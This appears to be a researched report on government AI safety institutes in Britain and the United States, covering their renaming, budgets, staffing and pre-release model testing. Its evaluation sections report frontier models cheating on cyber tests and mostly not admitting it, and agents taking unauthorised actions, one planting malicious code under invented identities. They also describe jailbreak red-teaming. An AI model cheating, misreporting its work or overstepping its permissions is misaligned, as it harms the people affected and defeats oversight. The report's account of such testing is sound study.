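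On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system compared with, say, an internet search.

The centre still publishes methods and some assessments of Chinese models, but it seems to publish no assessments of the leading American ones. Transformer noticed the same gap in the reports that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable. These listed vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none from the American centre.

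### The October name and the move towards the White House

In late September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The administration uses the new term for all AI, including ordinary systems. By 30 September NIST had retitled its AI web page *Super intelligence*, but still described its work there as research, testing, guidelines and standards. In October the US centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matched the administration's new term, and there is little sign that the centre gained new duties.

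On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them. On 3 December Reuters reported that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This leaves much of the checking to company staff and private auditors. The government's testers have a role in a separate voluntary framework for testing models before release.

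CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that President Trump announced a new task force on 4 October. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal AI policy and dealing with industry and public groups. The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", responsible for coordinating the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

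The US centre thus had a new layer of coordination above it, and its own chain of command soon began to change. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on unnamed sources and describe reporting lines moving towards the White House, although "informally" suggests that the centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

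Critics told the Associated Press they feared that politics might interfere with decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such posts. Others replied that an office close to the president could gain prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

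A testing body that stays at arm's length can be independent and still have no effect. Earlier in 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Transformer reported that the centre had apparently tested the model involved only days before it went offline. The centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

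The record supports the worry more strongly, though. Cairncross, who would oversee the three officials, helped stop the centre's public reports. Closeness also had not brought a larger regular budget by November.

Britain's experience suggests that an institute's distance from political leaders matters less than what its testers are free to do. The British institute is now part of the prime minister's department, and its staff have long had ties to his office and to the intelligence services. But it has kept publishing, and companies still credit it with finding faults in their models. If the American centre could publish unwelcome results from inside the White House, much of the objection to moving it there would no longer apply.

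### Bills to put the role into law

The administration could easily change the US centre because Congress has never written the centre's duties into law. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to follow its advice. Several bills would change this, ranging from protecting the existing centre to creating a regulator.

The most modest proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June 2026. Transformer reported that the bill would write the centre's current functions into law, raise its funding somewhat and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War. They argue that the Commerce Department's main purpose, economic growth, can conflict with safety, while the Energy Department has national security expertise and an agreement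 with AI companies on supercomputing. Any of these moves might never happen, and would take years if it did.

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further by moving the centre from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department and having it license the organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and Democrats' opposition to that provision left it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

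By early December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer described in another article, *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, which the centre has never had:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this power to block models, but would not itself set binding federal safety standards.
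- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act is known to have a Republican backer.

### The Network drops "safety" too

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The British government announced the change on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, though some accounts date it to 2026. The official reason was that the members' priorities had evolved and that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology.

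All ten founding members stayed, including the United States. Britain became Network Coordinator, a new role in which it helps shape how members measure AI. This partly addresses CSIS's 2024 advice that the members should think about leadership, but the announcement mentioned no power to bind members or make them share results.

The Network's work since then has been technical. Its members published a list of agreed practices and unsettled questions for automated tests, which NIST announced in *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. In the announcement, NIST wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had founded the Network in November 2024, seven months before the centre took that name. NIST evidently regards the old institute and the new centre as the same body.

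NAAIMES (2026), a July 2026 guide named after the Network's new initials, covers a wider range of tests, including some that measure uplift. It also covers propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way rather than what it can do.

### A narrower mission or a safer name?

Governments may have renamed the institutes because they had given up part of the mission, or as a concession to keep the testing going. The table compares each body's official duties before and after it was first renamed.

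| Body | Stated tasks before | Stated tasks after | What the later statement left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Test for dual-use skills, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control (2023) | Study serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime (2025) | Bias, which the government excluded by name |
| US centre | Test models, write guidelines and do research on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights (2024) | Test American and foreign models, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks and foreign influence, and write security guidelines (2025) | Individual rights |
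| The Network | Cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development (2024) | Build up the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI and share best practices (2025) | Inclusion as a separate aim |

Both governments shortened the list of harms by removing or playing down harms to individuals, such as discrimination, and keeping those related to national security. For someone who worries mainly about biased decisions, the narrowing is real and the new names describe it fairly.

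Testing for dangerous capabilities continued almost unchanged under the new names. The status of work on loss of control is less clear, because the official statements on the renaming gave it little prominence. The Network's members do still test how models tend to behave, which is relevant to loss of control. In July 2026, Paul Christiano was still the American centre's head of AI safety, a year after the centre dropped "safety" from its name.

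It is harder to show that the renaming saved the testing. Axios wrote that the Trump administration spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" of the Biden years, yet the centre kept its main work through that year. The new name may have protected it, but the centre also had support from AI companies and from members of both parties, and it might have survived under its old name.

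Any protection the new name gave the American centre did not last. In 2026, about a year after the word "safety" was removed from its name, the centre lost its directors and its freedom to publish. Those losses damaged its public role more than the renaming did, but they would not appear in a comparison of mission statements.

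## Budget records: what the institutes receive and what it pays for

Britain gives its institute between $80 million and $90 million a year, roughly eight times what the American centre receives. The other institutes with known budgets receive amounts much closer to the American centre's.

Governments announce this money in different currencies and over periods of one to five years, so the table converts each figure to US dollars a year. The rate for pounds, $1 = £0.7472, comes from Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The other conversions assume rounded rates of CA$1.40, A$1.50, S$1.30, 1,400 won and 90 rupees to the dollar, which are accurate enough to show the scale.

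| Institute | Original figure | Period | US dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, budget reported by the institute | £66 million | One financial year | $88 million |
| United Kingdom, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | Probably 2026-27 to 2029-30 | $80 million |
| United Kingdom, addition of October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated | $161 million in total |
| United States | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million |
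| Canada | CA$50 million | Five years | $7 million |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Four years | $5 million |
| Singapore | S$10 million | One year | $8 million |
| South Korea | 10 to 20 billion won (tentative) | One year | $7 million to $14 million |
| India | ₹20 crore (200 million rupees) | Not stated | $2 million in total |

The last five rows show commonly cited sums from around the time those countries set up their institutes, and they are less certain than the British and American figures. The table leaves out Japan, France and the EU AI Office because they lack a comparable yearly figure.

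Britain is the exception. The six other budgets together would come to less than $50 million, even taking the top of the South Korean range and assuming India spent its whole sum in one year. The American budget is similar to Canada's or Singapore's, but it looks small because the centre tests models from the leading companies, most of them American.

### Britain's budget and the extra £120 million

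The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. In its June 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years, the UK government gave the institute £240 million as part of more than £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the institute's £240 million covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year.

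That average fits the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, which put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. The average is uncertain because the Spending Review set day-to-day budgets only up to 2028-29 and capital budgets for a year longer. If the £240 million covers three years, it would come to £80 million a year, or about $107 million. Either way, the British institute is much better funded than it appeared in 2024, when Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030.

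The four-year average is slightly below the £66 million the institute already reports. On that reading, the Spending Review kept the institute at about its existing size.

On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. Twelve days earlier, the AI minister had set out plans for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said the institute would take a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards.

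The chancellor, John Healey, included the £120 million in the Budget on 28 October, as Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported for the newspaper City AM. Neither the Treasury's announcement nor Koopman's report gives the years it covers, and the years make a large difference:

- Spread over the four years from 2026-27, it would add £30 million a year and bring the average to £90 million, or about $120 million.
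- Spread over the three years from 2027-28, it would add £40 million a year and bring the budget to £100 million, or about $134 million.
- Spent in a single year, it would triple the budget for that year and then stop.

The total is clearer than the yearly rate. If the £120 million is on top of the whole Spending Review settlement, as the word "additional" implies, the institute's promised funding rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million. Later plans could change this, since HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a future spending review.

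### The American centre and the bill to raise its funding

For fiscal year 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, a month into the next fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported the figure as $10 million a year.

The bill to write the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. The House Committee on Science, Space and Technology approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" for the number of duties it gave the centre. He offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, which would have given the centre more than the British institute's £66 million.

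Obernolte said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, but he expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the question to endanger the bill. Obernolte offered a second amendment, to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and withdrew it for much the same reason. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because more money is of limited use if the centre cannot hire people to run the tests.

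An authorisation only permits a level of funding, and Congress provides the money through separate appropriations. This bill alone would therefore not give the centre either $20 million or $100 million. Congress could authorise $100 million a year and continue to appropriate $10 million.

After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing, according to ABC News. OpenAI is one of the companies whose models the centre tests, so its support suggests that developers find the centre useful or at least tolerable, but it is weaker evidence that the centre's testing is demanding.

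### Staff and pay

The British institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff by the summer of 2026, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of the science ministry that then housed it. In October Narayan also spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts. The minister compared the institute with Britain's factory inspectorate, which began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison works for size but not for powers, because the inspectorate enforced laws and the institute does not.

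The AI Security Institute pays AI specialists outside the usual scale for government technologists, because ordinary civil service salaries would not attract many of them. In a job advert, it says that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top of the range, the base is about £75,000 and the allowance nearly doubles it. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base salary alone, so raising the allowance costs it less than raising the base by the same amount.

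On these figures, a technical employee costs the institute roughly £77,000 to £167,000 a year, including the pension contribution but not employer taxes. A hundred would cost £8 million to £17 million, at most about a quarter of £66 million. The full wage bill is higher, because the institute has more than 100 technical staff and also employs people in policy, operations and strategy. Even so, a good part of the budget must go on things other than technical salaries.

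If it paid the top British rate, the American centre could employ about 45 specialists, with nothing left for computing, travel or contractors. With $100 million it could employ a larger staff than Britain's, provided that Congress also lifted the cap on experts.

Pay is only part of what attracts specialists. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute advertises its early access to unreleased models and its links to the prime minister's office, and few other employers can offer both.

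### Compute

Researchers need computing power to run large numbers of tests, and to train their own models and study how they work internally. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public compute through the government's AI Research Resource (a group of supercomputers for researchers) and its programme for an even larger machine.

The £1.5 billion is the value of machines that the institute shares with universities and start-ups, and is more than 22 times the institute's yearly budget of £66 million. Priority access lets the institute go to the front of the queue for these machines. Nobody can add the value of the institute's compute to its budget without knowing how much of the machines' time it uses.

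The shared machines also make it hard to separate safety spending from capability spending. The Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource so that British researchers and start-ups could advance AI, which is mostly capability work. The same expansion gives the institute more computing power for its tests. A government that counted the whole expansion as spending on AI development would therefore undercount its support for safety.

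### Grants to outside researchers

The institute also funds research elsewhere. Its largest known grant programme is the Alignment Project, which Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* puts at £15 million. The UK government described grants of up to £1 million each for researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

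The grants include credits because academic researchers often cannot afford to experiment on large models. Grants can also let people the institute could not hire, such as a mathematician or cognitive scientist with a university post, work on one alignment problem for a year or two without joining the civil service. But the institute has less control over the work because grant holders choose their own methods, and they usually cannot see the confidential material that companies share with the institute.

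The £15 million comes from several funders, including the British institute, the Canadian AI safety institute, AWS, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The British institute describes the sum as money it can "mobilise", which is a fair word for pooled funding. Adding the full £15 million to the British budget would overstate that budget, and then adding Canada's contribution to the Canadian budget would count that money twice.

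### The institutes beside their governments' AI development budgets

Comparing an institute's budget with its own government's other AI spending avoids some of the problems of a worldwide ratio, and the same ministers decided both amounts.

In Britain's 2025 Spending Review, the institute's £240 million came to at most 12 per cent of the AI package. The government set aside about twice as much, up to £500 million, for a Sovereign AI Unit to help British AI companies grow. It also gave £48 million to a programme for AI courses, scholarships and career paths. Much of the rest was for computing.

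Canada put a smaller share into safety. Its federal budget of April 2024 provided CA$50 million for the institute, about 2 per cent of a CA$2.4 billion AI package, and CA$2 billion for computing power for Canadian researchers and companies. India's share was smaller still. In March 2024 the government approved about ₹10,370 crore over five years for its national AI programme, and the ₹20 crore for safety is about 0.2 per cent of that.

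These percentages show how ministers ranked the institutes among their plans for AI. They are less useful for comparing safety spending with capability spending, because supercomputers cost far more than testers, AI courses are not capability work in the usual sense, and safety researchers use some of the computing counted as capability spending. India's institute also relies on universities and other partners that have their own budgets.

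The result can even reverse when the classification changes, as it does with Britain's package of October 2026. The items that Reuters listed add up to about £620 million:

| Purpose | Amount | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against biological and cyber threats | £295 million | Biosecurity laboratory, medical countermeasures, two cyber-defence projects |
| Testing and research at the UK institute | £120 million | Model tests, research, technical standards |
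| British AI companies and technology | £138 million | Investment fund, research and procurement contracts, chip design academy |
| Other | £68 million | Regional projects, economic research, a prize for uses of AI in public policy |

If all the security spending counts as safety, the government put three times as much into safety as into developing British AI. If only the institute's £120 million counts, it put slightly less into safety than into development. The wider count includes a laboratory that uses AI to detect dangerous pathogens and a project that uses AI agents to defend networks. These protect people from threats that AI may make worse, but they do not test AI systems or make them less likely to cause harm.

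The narrower count is closer to what people usually mean when they call for safety spending to keep pace with capability spending. The broader count still matters for policy, because vaccines and secure networks would reduce the damage if safeguards on AI models failed.

### New money and repeated announcements

British ministers often announce the same money more than once, so adding up the headlines gives too large a total. The Treasury set out about £600 million for AI on 24 October 2026, and Healey presented more than £700 million in the Budget four days later. Koopman noted that ministers had announced much of the package in advance, so the two sums overlap almost entirely. The institute received an extra £120 million that week, but counting it in both announcements would give £240 million.

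New items on Budget day included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. This is close to the institute's own work on loss of control, but the money is for a different unit.

Funding for British AI companies is harder to follow:

| Date | Announcement | New or repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | New in the Spending Review |
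| November 2025 | The government sets up the unit, with up to £500 million behind it | Repeated |
| March 2026 | £500 million for starting and expanding AI companies | Probably repeated |
| October 2026 | £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund | The Treasury calls it additional |

AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reported the March commitment, which the previous chancellor, Rachel Reeves, made in a speech. The commitment was probably part of a larger announcement. Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader* described a "record" £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technologies. DSIT counts up to £2 billion for quantum technology, which would leave £500 million for AI, the same amount already promised to the Sovereign AI Unit.

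The government may have announced the same £500 million for AI companies more than once, though matching sums do not prove it. Counting each announcement as new money would give a total of £1.5 billion by March 2026 and, if the money was the same, make the institute's share look much smaller than it was.

The £120 million for the institute looks like new money, since the Treasury called it additional and it does not match any earlier promise. The Treasury could still have taken it from another programme, and an increase for one institute does not always raise a government's total spending on AI safety.

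### Costs and resources outside the budgets

The most valuable thing an institute receives may be access rather than money. Companies give the British institute early access to their models and let it see how they develop them. Without that help, a larger budget would pay for tests of models that the public can already use. An institute with little money and good access could learn more about the newest systems than a well-funded one without it.

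The new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, gives some idea of what company support might be worth. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. They also mean that the lab, a public body, will depend on two private suppliers for much of its work. An institute that relies on free access to the models it is supposed to judge also depends on the companies that supply them, though no figure has been published for what that access is worth.

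The British institute's job adverts also mention secondments, in which someone works at the institute while remaining employed elsewhere. If the home employer pays some or all of the salary, that person hardly appears in the institute's accounts. The institute's wider ministry also brought in outside experts through an exchange programme. A headcount might include such people while the budget does not, so dividing the budget by the headcount gives a poor estimate of the cost per employee.

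Governments also fund AI safety work at other bodies. In the United States, the centre's $10 million excludes any money the National Security Agency and its partners spend on measuring models' cyber abilities. Britain's £40 million agentic security unit is also outside its institute's budget. As more agencies take up this work, an institute's budget becomes a worse guide to its government's total effort.

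Most of the figures in this comparison are plans. "Up to $10 million" and "up to £500 million" are spending limits, and a body that cannot fill its vacancies may spend much less. A government can also cut a five-year promise halfway through. Audited accounts would show what an institute spent, but an institute inside a large ministry is a small part of the ministry's total. For example, £60 million is about 0.4 per cent of the £15.9 billion that the British science ministry planned to spend in 2026-27.

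## Published tests and research: what the institutes have produced

The UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by mid-2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The public has seen only part of this work. Until December 2025, the UK institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

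### How a test before release works

In one of the best-documented tests, from May to August 2025, the UK institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The test covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Testing a company's models starts with a voluntary agreement, under which the company still decides which models to hand over and when. The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and NIST announced that the institute would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US centre in 2026.

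The AI Security Institute concentrates on testing systems that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and it has used the amount of training compute as a rough guide to which systems those are. It acknowledges that this method could miss other dangerous systems.

OpenAI gave the British testers access that customers don't get: unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off its system for banning accounts.

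Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure what it can do separately from how well its safeguards work. A model that refuses every dangerous question would score low on knowledge, even if a determined attacker could still get the answers out of it.

The testers then looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of forbidden request. When they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforces its policies, or retrained the classifiers that screen for harmful content.

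The developer sees the detailed results first and may then fix a problem, add a safeguard, or release the model as it is. The public usually gets a summary, which in this case came in September, a month after GPT-5 went on sale. techUK (2024), a trade association, said the institute's policy was to keep its methods confidential, so that nobody can game the tests, and to publish selected results without sensitive material.

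### What the published tests found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, combines two years of the institute's results. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of cyber tasks at apprentice level, meaning work for someone with one to three years' experience. By late 2025 the best models completed half. Over the same period, the success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

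In one biology experiment, the institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, which indicates a clear effect of uncertain size. The experiment tested only written plans, but the institute reports from internal studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

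The findings on safeguards bear more directly on the debate over spending. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but an expert needed about 10 minutes to break one leading model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. More capable models were not much harder to attack in general. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

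Scores on the alignment test that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked general capability, but robust safeguards seem to need dedicated work. This is a reason to fund them separately, though it does not show how much money they need.

The institute does not name the models or companies in its charts, so customers cannot use the charts to choose a safer product. It also warned that it may underestimate what models can do. The figures have also gone out of date quickly. In December 2025, models struggled with most stages of a simulated attack on a computer network, but by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one from start to finish.

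In the same month as the trends report, the AI Security Institute published a study of political persuasion in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers compared how their views changed with changes in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training in persuasion made a bigger difference, raising the effect by as much as 51 per cent. With this training, small open models could rival much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

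The participants had agreed to sit through a conversation, which most voters would not do with a campaign's chatbot. The institute got a more reassuring result in a separate experiment, where people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet.

In July 2026 the US centre and the British institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI used two main tests:

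- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the best models managed on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
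- The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, and an attack on it has 32 steps. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The testers published these results a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. This gave defenders some notice but could not stop the weights from being released. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that the designers had deliberately included.

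The UK institute then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

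The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. An ordinary user therefore could not expect the same result. The test is still useful to people who run networks, because attackers may get past safeguards or wait for an open model of similar ability.

### Inspect and the work on better tests

Inspect, free testing software that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, may have reached more people than any single evaluation. A tester supplies a set of tasks, chooses how the model will attempt them and with what tools, and sets a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the tasks and logs what the model did, so another group can repeat the test or look for mistakes. Its users include the research groups METR and Epoch AI. An add-on, Inspect Cyber, does the same for tests in which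 an AI agent attacks a computer system.

In July 2026 the UK institute checked whether five frontier models would cheat in its cyber tests. All five did, and most did not admit it when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Logs matter because a tester who looked only at the final score could mistake cheating for skill.

Two competent institutes can also get different results for the same model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US centre found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, to be about eight months behind the leading American models. The British institute put it and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. Both may be right, because the US centre measured overall capability and the British institute measured only cyber skills, but a minister's impression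 would depend on which figure they saw.

The Network has worked on this problem through joint exercises. In the third exercise, in July 2025, members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The members were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models, so the exercise produced lessons about method but few findings about risk.

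A year later the Network completed its first best-practice guide, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guide is voluntary and intended for outside evaluators. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the question, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and logging and debugging.

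Singapore's institute wrote a companion piece on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with instructions, company data and filters, any of which can fail. The institute advised evaluators to identify the particular system's risks, build a realistic setting, and judge both the result and how the system reached it. This is sensible work for an institute without much access to unreleased models, because far more organisations use AI systems than build frontier models.

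### Findings that changed a product

In July 2025 the US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers at first thought the flaws were harmless, then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The centre had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the fix came after release.

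Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. One of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of problems rather than block only that attack.

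The main evidence in these cases comes from the companies, whose accounts the institutes endorse. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. NIST credits the centre's research with "concrete security improvements" and refers to the same posts.

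The accounts from the companies and the institutes are good evidence that the institutes find real problems and that developers fix some of them. They are specific about what changed, and a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product. Both sides did have reasons to present the work favourably, since the companies wanted to look responsible and the institutes useful. None of the accounts describes a release that a company delayed or cancelled because of an institute's finding.

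In August 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs at the British institute, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The incident changed practice among both testers and developers.

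The AI Security Institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. It resumed most of the work. Anthropic also paused some outside cyber tests. It later found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of its own simulations with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that the institute's finding caused the improvement, and Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict behaviour in real use.

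### Voluntary access and short deadlines

The British institute lost some of its access within weeks of the incident, when Anthropic declined in early September to submit Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review future frontier models. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not explain why this model was different.

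Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that a senior official said this was the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, the policy may also explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic has not confirmed that.

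The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he answered that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). The episode showed that even when a developer is willing, the British institute needs the American government not to object.

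Time also limits what outside evaluators can do. Their access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days, and some have had less than a week. Longer access lets them design tests for a particular model, repeat them and correct errors, but it takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch.

The UK institute's research suggests how much a rushed test can underestimate a model's abilities. Its staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A team with four days would probably have reported the lower score, and the developer might have relied on it.

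The institutes and companies increasingly continue testing between launches, which lets testers learn a company's systems and find subtler problems. Anthropic gave the same reasons for long collaborations and kept daily contact with the testers during critical periods. Continuous testing works well for safeguards, which a company can update at any time, but less well for a new model's capabilities, which testers cannot measure until the model exists.

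The British institute has no power to delay a release and has never claimed that as part of its job. Its supporters argue that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator, and the depth of access OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2025 supports this view. Critics can point to the autumn of 2026, when a company withheld a model without breaking any rule because the arrangement was informal.

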